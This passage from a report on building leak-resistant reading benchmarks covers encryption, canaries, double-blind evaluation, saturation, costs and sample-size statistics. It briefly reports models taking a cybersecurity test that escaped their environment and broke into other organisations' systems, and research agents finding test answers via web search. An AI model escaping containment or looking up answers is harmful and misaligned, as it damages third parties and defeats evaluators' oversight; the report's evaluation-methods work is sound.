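| Double-blind evaluation | Exposure through a model's interface | Familiarity with similar tests | The chance to inspect the questions |

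Encryption takes the least effort of these for a public test. Jacovi and colleagues suggest putting the data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. The password can be public because the purpose is to keep the text from crawlers, not from people who want to cheat. Ordinary compression is not enough, since some crawlers unpack compressed files. The download page should show only a few examples that the builder is willing to let into training data.

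Glockner and colleagues followed this advice when they released NeoQA, although the questions and articles printed in their paper are in plain text. They also chose the CC BY-ND 4.0 licence, which forbids sharing altered versions. RepLiQA has the more permissive CC BY 4.0 licence, and Monteiro and colleagues only ask users not to train on it. Anyone who finds more misplaced questions in RepLiQA can therefore publish a corrected copy, whereas only NeoQA's builders can publish or authorise a corrected version of their test.

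A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that the builder puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and delete the files that contain it. A tester can give a model the beginning of the string and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the string was in its training data, though perhaps on a page about the benchmark rather than in the test itself. If it doesn't, the test may still have leaked, because someone may have copied the documents without the string. A related idea is to watermark test data so that it is easier to detect, which Jacovi and colleagues described in 2023 as unexplored.

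Invented names can also help developers find test material in their training data. A quotation or summary of the clinic notice would probably leave out a random string at the bottom of the file but keep "Ostlewick Lane Clinic". The builder could give developers a list of such names to search for, which would reveal very little about the answers.

### Double-blind evaluation

Until recently, testing a proprietary model on private questions required one side to trust the other. Either the evaluator sent the questions to the developer's computers, or the developer gave the evaluator a copy of the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of a third arrangement. The model and the questions are placed in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into, and cryptographic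 checks verify that the enclave is keeping both secret.

OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the trial, gives more detail in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Each side used the software to submit its confidential files and approve what would run in the enclave. The evaluation group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, which produces benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on unreleased questions of its own. Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including the old open model GPT-2.

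The trial shows that the method works with material that both sides want to protect, but it used a lightweight model well behind Google's current ones. The enclaves also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the cryptographic guarantees to protect their questions from Google. A small research group would need a developer's cooperation to copy this, and Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part. For most benchmark builders, an agreement that forbids storing or training on the questions is more realistic. Google used such agreements before the trial.

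Strict secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If an enclave hides a model's responses from its developer, the developer can't point out wrong reference answers. The evaluator should therefore have independent people answer a sample of the questions before the test.

### Looking up the answers during the test

A model with web search can find a test's answers without having trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using systems that run many searches and read web pages before answering. They used six sets of medical questions and did most of the work with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system from Alibaba whose searches they could inspect. On MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, Tongyi DeepResearch found a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or about 24%.

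Its accuracy on MedMCQA was about 97% when it found an answer in this way, compared with 87.3% overall. Some of the difference may arise because widely copied questions are easier. The estimated effect on whole-test scores was smaller, at most 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Gemini Deep Research, a closed system, also visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark.

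In an earlier study, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for visits to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Wang and colleagues found that this misses many leaked answers, because exam questions also appear on forums and revision sites. They also found that a visit to a dataset's page does not always reveal an answer. They had a language model read the retrieved pages instead. On one benchmark that people had also checked by hand, this method found 83.3% of the leaked answers with no false alarms.

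Invented documents are especially easy to look up once they are public. A search for an invented hospital such as Ostlewick Lane Clinic could return only the benchmark and pages about it, rather than the thousands of pages that a real hospital's name returns. Encryption would keep the text out of search results, but a model that can download files and run code could decrypt it with the published password. Testers should turn off web search and other tools for a reading test, since the reference document contains everything the model needs.

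Some commercial systems don't allow this, so someone has to read the search log instead. Angulo and colleagues argue that testers should report such checks with every score, because a benchmark's builder cannot know what access a model will have when somebody else runs the test. They don't accept telling the model not to look up answers as a safeguard, since that relies on the model obeying.

Even a closed environment can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and the tester had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. The incident doesn't show how often this happens. The risk is remote in a reading test that gives the model no tools, but it matters more to builders who test agents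 on large collections of files.

### Secret tests can also wear out

Keeping a test secret prevents models from learning its answers in advance, but it does not guarantee that the test will be durable, meaning that it will still distinguish the best models from one another years later. If every good model can answer all the questions about the clinic notice, the test no longer separates them, even if nobody outside the project has seen it.

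Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this loss of discrimination in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores close to the highest level that any model has reached. Their index depends on the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

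saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index approaches 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference between the public and private ones. Only four were private, so the study could have missed even a fairly large advantage for private benchmarks. It supports the weaker conclusion that secrecy alone doesn't guarantee a benchmark will stay useful for long.

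Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the trend in age was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on two tests, these same scores give an index of 0.84 for a test with 500 questions and 0.36 for one with 17,955, the size of a RepLiQA split.

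Keeping the test secret helps to prevent leaks, which can saturate a benchmark by raising every model's score towards the maximum. But a benchmark can also saturate because models get better at reading. If the top models all do equally well on a split that none of them has seen, they may have mastered that kind of question. Another split of the same difficulty would not separate them, so the builder would need to write harder questions.

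## Cost, scale and how many documents are enough

Harder questions take longer to write, and among benchmarks whose builders report pay or hours, the cost per question varies enormously. The number of questions a test needs depends mainly on how small a difference it has to detect. Builders can calculate that number before anyone writes a document.

### What the work cost

Monteiro and colleagues report that for each RepLiQA document, the vendor paid the writer 400 Indian rupees, the question annotator 75, the answer annotator 75 and the quality checker 70. The total is 620 rupees per document, or 124 rupees for each of its five questions, and about 11.1 million rupees for all 17,954 documents.

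At about 83 rupees to the dollar, the exchange rate in early March 2024 (Bank of Baroda, 2024), each document cost $7.47 and the whole dataset about $134,000. The paper does not date the work exactly, but the rate stayed between 82 and 83.5 throughout the 2023-24 financial year (ThePrint, *Indian Rupee exhibited lowest volatility in three years during 2023-24*, 2024). The total covers only pay, not the vendor's margin, which the paper does not give, or the researchers' time.

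The CL-bench and CL-bench Life papers report hours worked instead of pay. Glockner and colleagues report paying crowdworkers 35 cents per question, plus a bonus of $1.35, to check NeoQA. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

| Benchmark | Work covered | Rate | Total | Per question or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | Documents, questions, answers, checking | 620 rupees and 1 to 1.5 hours per document, excluding research | $134,000; 18,000 to 27,000 hours | $1.49; 12 to 18 minutes |
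| CL-bench | Documents, tasks, rubrics | About 20 expert hours per document | 10,000 hours | 5.3 hours |
| CL-bench Life | Source material, tasks, rubrics | About 13 expert hours per task | 5,265 hours | 13 hours |
| NeoQA | Human checking of 350 items | $1.70 per judgement, three judgements per item | $1,785 before platform fees; 88 hours | $5.10; 15 minutes |

Checking one NeoQA item therefore cost more than three times as much as producing one RepLiQA question and its share of the document. At that rate, checking all 7,348 NeoQA questions would have cost about $37,000, so it made sense to check a sample. NoCha, whose annotators had already read the novels, cost about $3.33 per pair of claims.

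Running the models is cheap by comparison. Monteiro and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all their experiments, which included having 18 models answer the 17,955 questions in the first split. Each of those answers therefore cost at most about a cent and a half on average.

### How precise a score is

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

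If a model scores 60% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same document are not. If a document is confusing, a model may get several of its questions wrong for the same reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a correction for tests with several questions per passage. The simplest version comes from medical research, where some trials assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, multiply the required sample by the design effect:

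design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between results on questions that share a document. If ρ is 0, sharing a document makes no difference, but if ρ is 1, a model gets either all of a document's questions right or all of them wrong, so questions after the first add no information.

With five questions per document and an assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.2 between results on questions about the same document, the design effect is 1.8. A test with 1,000 questions on 200 documents is therefore only as informative as 556 questions each on a different document, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

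Published results suggest that 0.2 is a reasonable assumption for ρ, though the true value may be higher on some benchmarks. Miller compared corrected and uncorrected standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. The corrected error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three. Solving the formula for ρ gives roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that every passage has the same number of questions.

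This also affects the leakage gap, because Monteiro and colleagues appear to have calculated their standard errors as if every question were independent. With the correction, chance is a likely explanation for any gap below about 1.0 points, up from 0.8.

### How many documents a comparison needs

Suppose the builder wants to detect a 5-point difference between two models that score about 60%. The usual standard is 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means that the test will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five, and will report a difference between equally good models one time in twenty. Rutterford and colleagues give the number of questions per model as

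n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true scores and *d* is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With scores of 57.5% and 62.5%, the formula gives about 1,500 independent questions. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.8 raises this to about 2,700 questions, or 540 documents with five questions each. If ρ were 0.1, about 420 documents would be enough, but if it were 0.5, the builder would need about 900.

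This calculation is for an unpaired comparison, which uses only the two models' overall scores. An unpaired comparison is the only option if the models answered different questions. If they answered the same questions, a paired comparison, which uses the difference between their scores on each question, usually needs fewer documents.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 250. Model A alone is right on 150 and model B alone on 100, so A scores 65% and B 60%. The 750 questions on which they agree don't show which model is better, but an unpaired comparison counts the uneven difficulty of those questions as error. If questions about the same document are treated as independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.2 points unpaired and 1.6 points paired.

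Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. The unpaired variance is twice that, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. For the six models in Mandujano Reyes (2026), *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, pairing saved only about a third.

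The table applies Wang's rule to models that score about 60%, with five questions per document and a ρ of 0.2.

| Difference to detect | Documents, unpaired | Documents, paired | Pay for the paired test at RepLiQA's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 70 | $500 |
| 5 points | 540 | 270 | $2,000 |
| 3 points | 1,500 | 750 | $5,600 |
| 2 points | 3,400 | 1,700 | $12,700 |
| 1 point | 13,600 | 6,800 | $51,000 |

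The paired figures may be too high, because a confusing document tends to lower both models' scores, so its effect partly cancels in the difference between them. Wang did not study questions that share a document, so a builder should estimate the size of this effect from a pilot.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point difference. But that example assumes that the questions are independent and that the scores include no randomness from the model's answers. For a reading test with five questions per document and right-or-wrong marking, the table implies about 3,750 questions.

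Ranking more than two models requires a larger sample than comparing two, because every extra pair is another chance of a false positive. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one difference 19% of the time. Among the six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. With 15 pairs, the strictest common correction divides the significance level by 15, which increases the number of questions needed by about 80%.

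Reporting a separate score for unanswerable questions also increases the number of documents needed. At RepLiQA's rate, 540 documents include only about 560 unanswerable questions. Detecting a 5-point difference on these questions alone with an unpaired comparison would require about 1,450 documents.

### More documents or more questions per document

A builder with a fixed budget can buy more documents or ask more questions about each one. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a paper on medical trials, gives a formula for the cheapest combination:

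m = √((c ÷ s) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

In a reading test, *c* is the cost of a document and *s* is the cost of each question about it. RepLiQA paid its writers 400 rupees per document, and the question, answer and checking fees came to 44 rupees per question. If ρ is 0.2, the best number is about six questions per document, close to RepLiQA's five. The next table shows the cost of detecting a 5-point difference with an unpaired comparison.

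| Questions per document | Documents | Questions | Pay at RepLiQA's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | $8,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | $5,300 |
| 5 | 540 | 2,700 | $4,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | 420 | 4,200 | $4,300 |
| 20 | 360 | 7,200 | $5,600 |

The cost barely changes between five and ten questions per document, so the builder does not need to know ρ exactly. The lower end of that range is safer because a 1,000-word document contains a limited number of facts worth asking about, and each added question could give away the answer to another. The formula does not account for either problem, since it assumes that the tenth question is as good as the first.

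The same reasoning applies to harder tasks. CL-bench has an average of 3.8 tasks per document, while CL-bench Life has only one. If results on tasks from the same document have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, those 3.8 tasks are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. Each independent task then takes roughly 8 expert hours, compared with 13 for CL-bench Life. The advantage may be smaller, since about half of CL-bench's tasks build on earlier ones and their results are probably more strongly correlated.

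Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the marks is cheaper still. This reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to paired differences than the choice of questions did. The gain is probably smaller on simple reading questions, because a model that finds a date in a document once will usually find it again.

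### Simple questions or hard tasks

At the $20.40 an hour that NeoQA's checkers earned, a CL-bench task would cost about $107, roughly 70 times as much as a RepLiQA question. Experts would probably charge more per hour. At RepLiQA's rates, $107 would pay for 14 documents.

Hard tasks are worth writing only if simple questions no longer separate the models, and a hard test also needs enough tasks. On CL-bench Life, the best model solved 19.3% of the tasks and the average was 13.8%, a gap of 5.5 points. With 405 tasks and one run per model, a paired comparison can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points, and an unpaired one about 7. A paired comparison can therefore only just distinguish the best model from an average one.

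Wang argues that making tasks very hard does not usually make up for having few of them. A single success is impressive if the task is a famous open problem, but most benchmark tasks are not like this, and the usual statistical standards apply once models start to solve some of them. Very small tests also need different methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that conventional error bars, such as those above, suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are unreliable for small specialised ones.

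Wang suggests getting more information from each task. CL-bench could do this by reporting the share of rubrics passed, though this would add less information than the same number of independent rubrics would. If results on a task's rubrics have a correlation of 0.5, 17 rubrics give only about as much information as two independent ones.

Language models can generate simple documents for almost nothing, but a larger test doesn't help if other models can guess what the generator invented.

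### One large release or a reserve

Releasing more documents makes scores more precise, but with diminishing returns, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of documents. One RepLiQA split can detect a difference of about 1.4 points between two models in a paired comparison. Releasing all five splits at once would have lowered that difference to 0.6 points. Few users need that much precision, so holding back four splits made little difference to them.

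The leakage gap determines how large each split has to be. It compares one model's scores on different documents, so the scores can't be paired by document, and a split the size of RepLiQA's can reliably detect a gap of about 2 points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes only 540 documents per split. Five splits of that size would cost about $20,000 at RepLiQA's rates, and RepLiQA has enough documents for 33 of them.

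The builder could instead commission each split when it is needed, which avoids paying for documents that may be too easy by the time anyone uses them. But different writers, or the same writers with more practice, may produce harder documents, and the gap in scores between splits would then reflect difficulty as well as leakage. Dividing a single batch at random avoids this problem, so it is better if the builder mainly wants to detect leaks.

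### Pay and working conditions

RepLiQA paid 620 rupees per document for a total of 1 to 1.5 hours of work by four people, or $5 to $7.50 an hour. Those hours exclude research, and another hour of research per document would lower the average to between $3 and $3.75. NeoQA's checkers earned several times as much, although this comparison is not adjusted for the cost of living.

With 85 writers, the average writer would have produced about three documents per working day and earned about 28,000 rupees ($340) a month. Women made up 74% of the writers but only 32% of the quality checkers. Monteiro and colleagues report that no one identified any risks to the workers and that no institutional review board (the committee that checks the ethics of research on people) was involved. They do not describe contracts or benefits, or say whether workers were paid for rejected documents.

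A builder who first calculates how many documents are needed can afford to spend more on each one. At $20.40 an hour and 2.5 hours per document, including research, a 540-document test would cost about $27,500, roughly a fifth of what RepLiQA's workers received in total.

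## What a score on unseen documents shows

If a model has never seen a document, memorisation cannot explain a high score on questions about it. But unseen text is not enough to make the test a measure of reading, because the score also depends on how hard the questions are, how the marker compares answers, and how well the model follows instructions about length and format. For the same reasons, a low score does not necessarily mean that the model read the document badly.

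### Why models scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA

In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues tested 16 models on both RepLiQA and TriviaQA, supplying the documents each time. All 16 had lower recall on RepLiQA. The table shows recall and F1 from these runs for seven of the models.

| Model | TriviaQA recall | RepLiQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | RepLiQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 86.5 | 46.4 | 82.8 | 48.8 |
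| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 60.9 | 83.4 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 64.4 | 48.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 59.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89.0 | 65.8 | 33.6 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.4 | 66.5 | 33.2 | 55.4 |

Monteiro and colleagues suggest that models may answer TriviaQA questions from memory. This is very likely, since GPT-4o scored higher on TriviaQA without the documents than with them. They also conclude that models "rely more on internal memory" than on the documents they receive, but comparing TriviaQA and RepLiQA scores can't show this. Even a model that read every document perfectly would score lower on RepLiQA if RepLiQA had harder questions or stricter marking.

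The scoring method clearly affects the comparison. Four of the 16 models (the two Claude models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Small) had a higher F1 on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, probably because the reference answers differ in length. TriviaQA's must mostly be short, because GPT-4o matched 77% of them exactly. Long replies therefore lose F1 on TriviaQA, but not recall. Many of RepLiQA's reference answers are whole sentences, and a short reply can't include all their words.

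The prompt made this worse by asking for an answer "as short, direct, and concise as possible". The reference answer to the question about Dr Moreno and lack of sleep has 19 words, not counting articles. "Increased risk of depression and anxiety" is a correct reply, but it contains only five of those words, so its recall is 0.26, lower than for repeating the question. Command R+, which had the largest drop in recall, wrote replies roughly three quarters as long as the reference answers. Mistral Large, which had the highest recall on RepLiQA, wrote replies nearly twice as long as the reference answers.

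Comparing meanings instead of words would help, but measures of meaning need checking too. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with reference answers to 15,000 Reddit questions. Word overlap was below 8%, but every model scored over 99% on similarity in meaning. A measure on which every model scores that high may not separate right answers from wrong ones. On RepLiQA, GPT-4o scored 92.7 on a similar measure, BERTScore, with the documents and still scored 84.0 without them.

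Unanswerable questions probably also affect the RepLiQA scores. Monteiro and colleagues left these questions out of the closed-book results and the charts that compare model sizes, but they do not say whether they left them out of the scores above. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4o and Haiku beats Sonnet in the charts, but both rankings are reversed in the table's recall scores. The simplest explanation is that the table includes the unanswerable questions.

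If so, 21% of each score measures whether the model declines to answer. A model gets full recall on an unanswerable question for replying "UNANSWERABLE" and normally none for anything else. GPT-4o's recall on the other questions was about 50 if it recognised every unanswerable one, and about 77, within 10 points of its TriviaQA score, if it recognised none. The same calculation puts Command R+ between 32 and 59, so the unanswerable questions can't explain most of its drop from its TriviaQA score.

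The known faults in the documents explain very little. Only 31 of the 3,591 documents in this split contain unfilled templates, and the experiment lost only one item to misplaced questions. Wrong "unanswerable" labels could matter more, but Monteiro and colleagues did not measure how common they are. They also report no human scores on either dataset, so we cannot tell how much harder RepLiQA's questions are than the other dataset's.

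Another result might have supported the memory explanation, but Monteiro and colleagues report it inconsistently. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B that Nvidia had trained to answer questions from documents. In their table, it scored 2.4 points higher than the ordinary version on RepLiQA and 7.4 points lower on TriviaQA. The text above the table describes the opposite pattern, and it is unclear which is right.

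### The same questions with and without the document

A stronger comparison is to ask a model the same questions with and without the document. The difficulty, reference answers and marking rule stay the same, so they can't account for a change in the score. GPT-4o's recall on RepLiQA's answerable questions was 8.6 without the documents and between 50 and 77 with them, a gain of at least 41 points. On TriviaQA, its score was 6 points lower with the documents.

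This is good evidence that GPT-4o needed RepLiQA's documents and used them. It doesn't show how well GPT-4o would read TriviaQA's documents if it remembered nothing about them, because a model that remembers an answer might have found it in the text anyway. To find out whether a model is using its memory or the document, a tester has to give it a document that contradicts what it remembers.

*LastingBench* (2025) does this by having a language model rewrite the question to contradict the original, while leaving the document unchanged. A model that still gives the original answer may have memorised it, or may have misread the new question and found the answer in the document. Changing the fact in the document instead, as with the clinic's £13 charge, avoids this problem.

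### Do larger models read better?

Monteiro and colleagues report that larger models did better on TriviaQA but not consistently on RepLiQA, and suggest that size improves recall more than it improves reading. They name three pairs in which the smaller model did better on RepLiQA: GPT-3.5 over GPT-4o, Claude Haiku over Sonnet, and Command R over Command R+. Monteiro and colleagues inferred some of the models' sizes from names and prices, because most of the developers do not publish them.

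The finding depends heavily on the choice of recall as the metric. The next table shows the larger model's score minus the smaller one's on the first RepLiQA split. The last column comes from a separate task in which each model read a document and chose its topic from a list of 17.

| Larger and smaller model | Recall | F1 | F1 on choosing the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.9 | +28.6 | +16.5 |
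| Claude 3 Sonnet, Haiku | +0.7 | +8.5 | not reported |
| Command R+, Command R | −3.8 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8B | +1.6 | +4.8 | +17.9 |
| Mistral Large, Small | +7.9 | −6.6 | +0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 8x7B | +1.8 | +4.2 | +7.8 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B, 7B | −2.2 | +22.8 | +53.2 |

By F1, the larger model leads in six of the seven pairs, including all three that Monteiro and colleagues name. It also leads in every pair tested on choosing the topic, where the correct answer is a short label from the list, so answer length isn't a problem. That result isn't conclusive, because choosing a topic takes less careful reading than finding a detail. But longer replies tend to score higher on recall, and GPT-3.5's were about two and a half times as long as GPT-4o's relative to the reference answers. This evidence doesn't support choosing a small model on the grounds that it reads better.

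These models also date from 2024, and later work with RepLiQA has had other aims. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), for example, used the April 2025 split to test a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, because models could not have memorised the answers. A fair test of the effect of model size today would compare several sizes from one model family, grade the replies on meaning, and score unanswerable questions separately.

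### New questions matched to an old test

To measure how much a model's familiarity with an old test inflates its score, a builder needs new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created such a set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

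Annotators working for the data company Scale AI each read three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve. They were not allowed to use language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Since models do worse on problems with large numbers, Zhang and colleagues then removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

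Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, the newly written set, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group of 14 solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new set is probably not harder. Two older models also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence. One of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its score had almost no room to fall.

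The table gives the published accuracy, in percent, for seven of the models. The last column comes from a second run with a different prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
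| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the strongest models showed almost none. For a model that scores about 70%, the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of less than 3.5 points could be due to chance. Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. With the other prompt, DeepSeekMath's GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76%, and it went from scoring slightly higher on the new problems than on GSM8K to scoring 6.4 points lower. A single model's result is therefore weak evidence unless a second prompt produces a similar one.

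A real drop doesn't prove that a model memorised the questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have exposed it to solution steps but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Developers can also inflate a score without a leak, by training on similar problems or keeping whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

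GSM1k cost about $180,000 in pay, including the difficulty checks. That is roughly $149 per problem, a hundred times the pay per question for RepLiQA. GSM1k has also lost its main advantage, because its test problems are now public on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face.

### Rewording the old questions instead

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new documents, but it misses much of the inflation. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote two new versions each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, without changing the facts or the answers. Five open models showed no more advantage on the public wording than rewording alone could explain. However, *CleanScore* could rule out an advantage of more than about five points for only four of the ten combinations of model and test.

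Opoku and Banahene then leaked 100 items to four models on purpose. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two wordings would reveal only about 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that this kind of test misses 76% of the effect (confidence interval 50% to 113%).

Rewording can also make contamination look worse than it is. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which rewording lowered the HellaSwag scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. They therefore also reword private questions that no model has seen, to measure how much rewording alone changes the score.

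A builder could apply the GSM1k method to TriviaQA by commissioning invented documents of the same length and style. The new questions would need equally short answers and evidence from the same number of sentences. To compare difficulty, the builder should give both sets of questions, with their documents, to people and to models that have not trained on TriviaQA but can score well above zero.

*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a similar check on individual questions. The tester gives each question to a panel of models that predate the test, or whose training data is known to be clean, and measures its difficulty by the share that answer correctly. The tester then compares groups of questions with the same mix of difficulties. Easy questions are often short and formulaic, and may also be the most likely to recur online, so without this correction a tester could mistake their easiness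 for contamination.

### What CL-bench's low scores measure

Dou and colleagues published the first CL-bench results in February 2026. The ten models they tested solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, which looks like strong evidence that models learn poorly from unfamiliar text. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1% and GPT-5.2 at 18.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest at 13.2%. The models date from 2025, so the scores do not show what current models can do. Epoch AI, a research group, charts newer results from the project's public leaderboard.

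One reason for the low scores is the rule that an answer must pass every rubric. In one example, a user asked for help with an urgent drone delivery and wanted to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out a required request for airspace and the details of the drone and its destination. The answer scored zero because it passed only two of the four rubrics.

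This rule also exaggerates differences between models. With 17 independent rubrics per task, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% corresponds to passing about 92% of them, and GPT-5.2's score to about 90%. A pass rate of 95% would raise the share of tasks solved to 42%. A model can therefore get most of the details right and still solve few tasks.

This rule also makes the marker's mistakes matter more. If the marker wrongly fails 1% of the rubrics that an answer satisfies, a perfect answer to a task with 17 rubrics has only an 84% chance of passing. The marker was GPT-5.1, which marked its own solutions too. To test for bias, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max mark solutions as well, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. That makes a large bias unlikely, but GPT-5.1 leads Claude by only 2.6 points, and disagreement on a few percent of tasks could reverse their order.

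Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. A failed answer can have several faults, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of GPT-5.1's failures | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the document | 55.3% | 55.3–66.3% |
| Misused something in the document | 61.5% | 60.0–66.0% |
| Broke a format rule | 35.3% | 33.0–45.8% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 0.3–3.3% |

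The paper does not give the overlap between these faults, so it is hard to tell how much format affects the scores. Ignoring format would leave GPT-5.1's score at 23.7% if every answer that broke a format rule also had another fault, and would raise it to about 51% if none did. Many of the format rules are in the documents, so breaking one can be a failure to learn from the text. But a user who wants to know whether a model understood a contract may not care if it left out a heading.

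Length is another possible cause. Every model solved fewer tasks as the input got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest inputs and the longest. The hardest category, empirical discovery and simulation, also has the longest inputs on average. Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores there to how hard it is to infer a general rule from examples. Yet GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks in that category based on experimental data, more than its average in any of the other three categories. Padding the shorter documents with irrelevant text would show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

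### What a builder can claim

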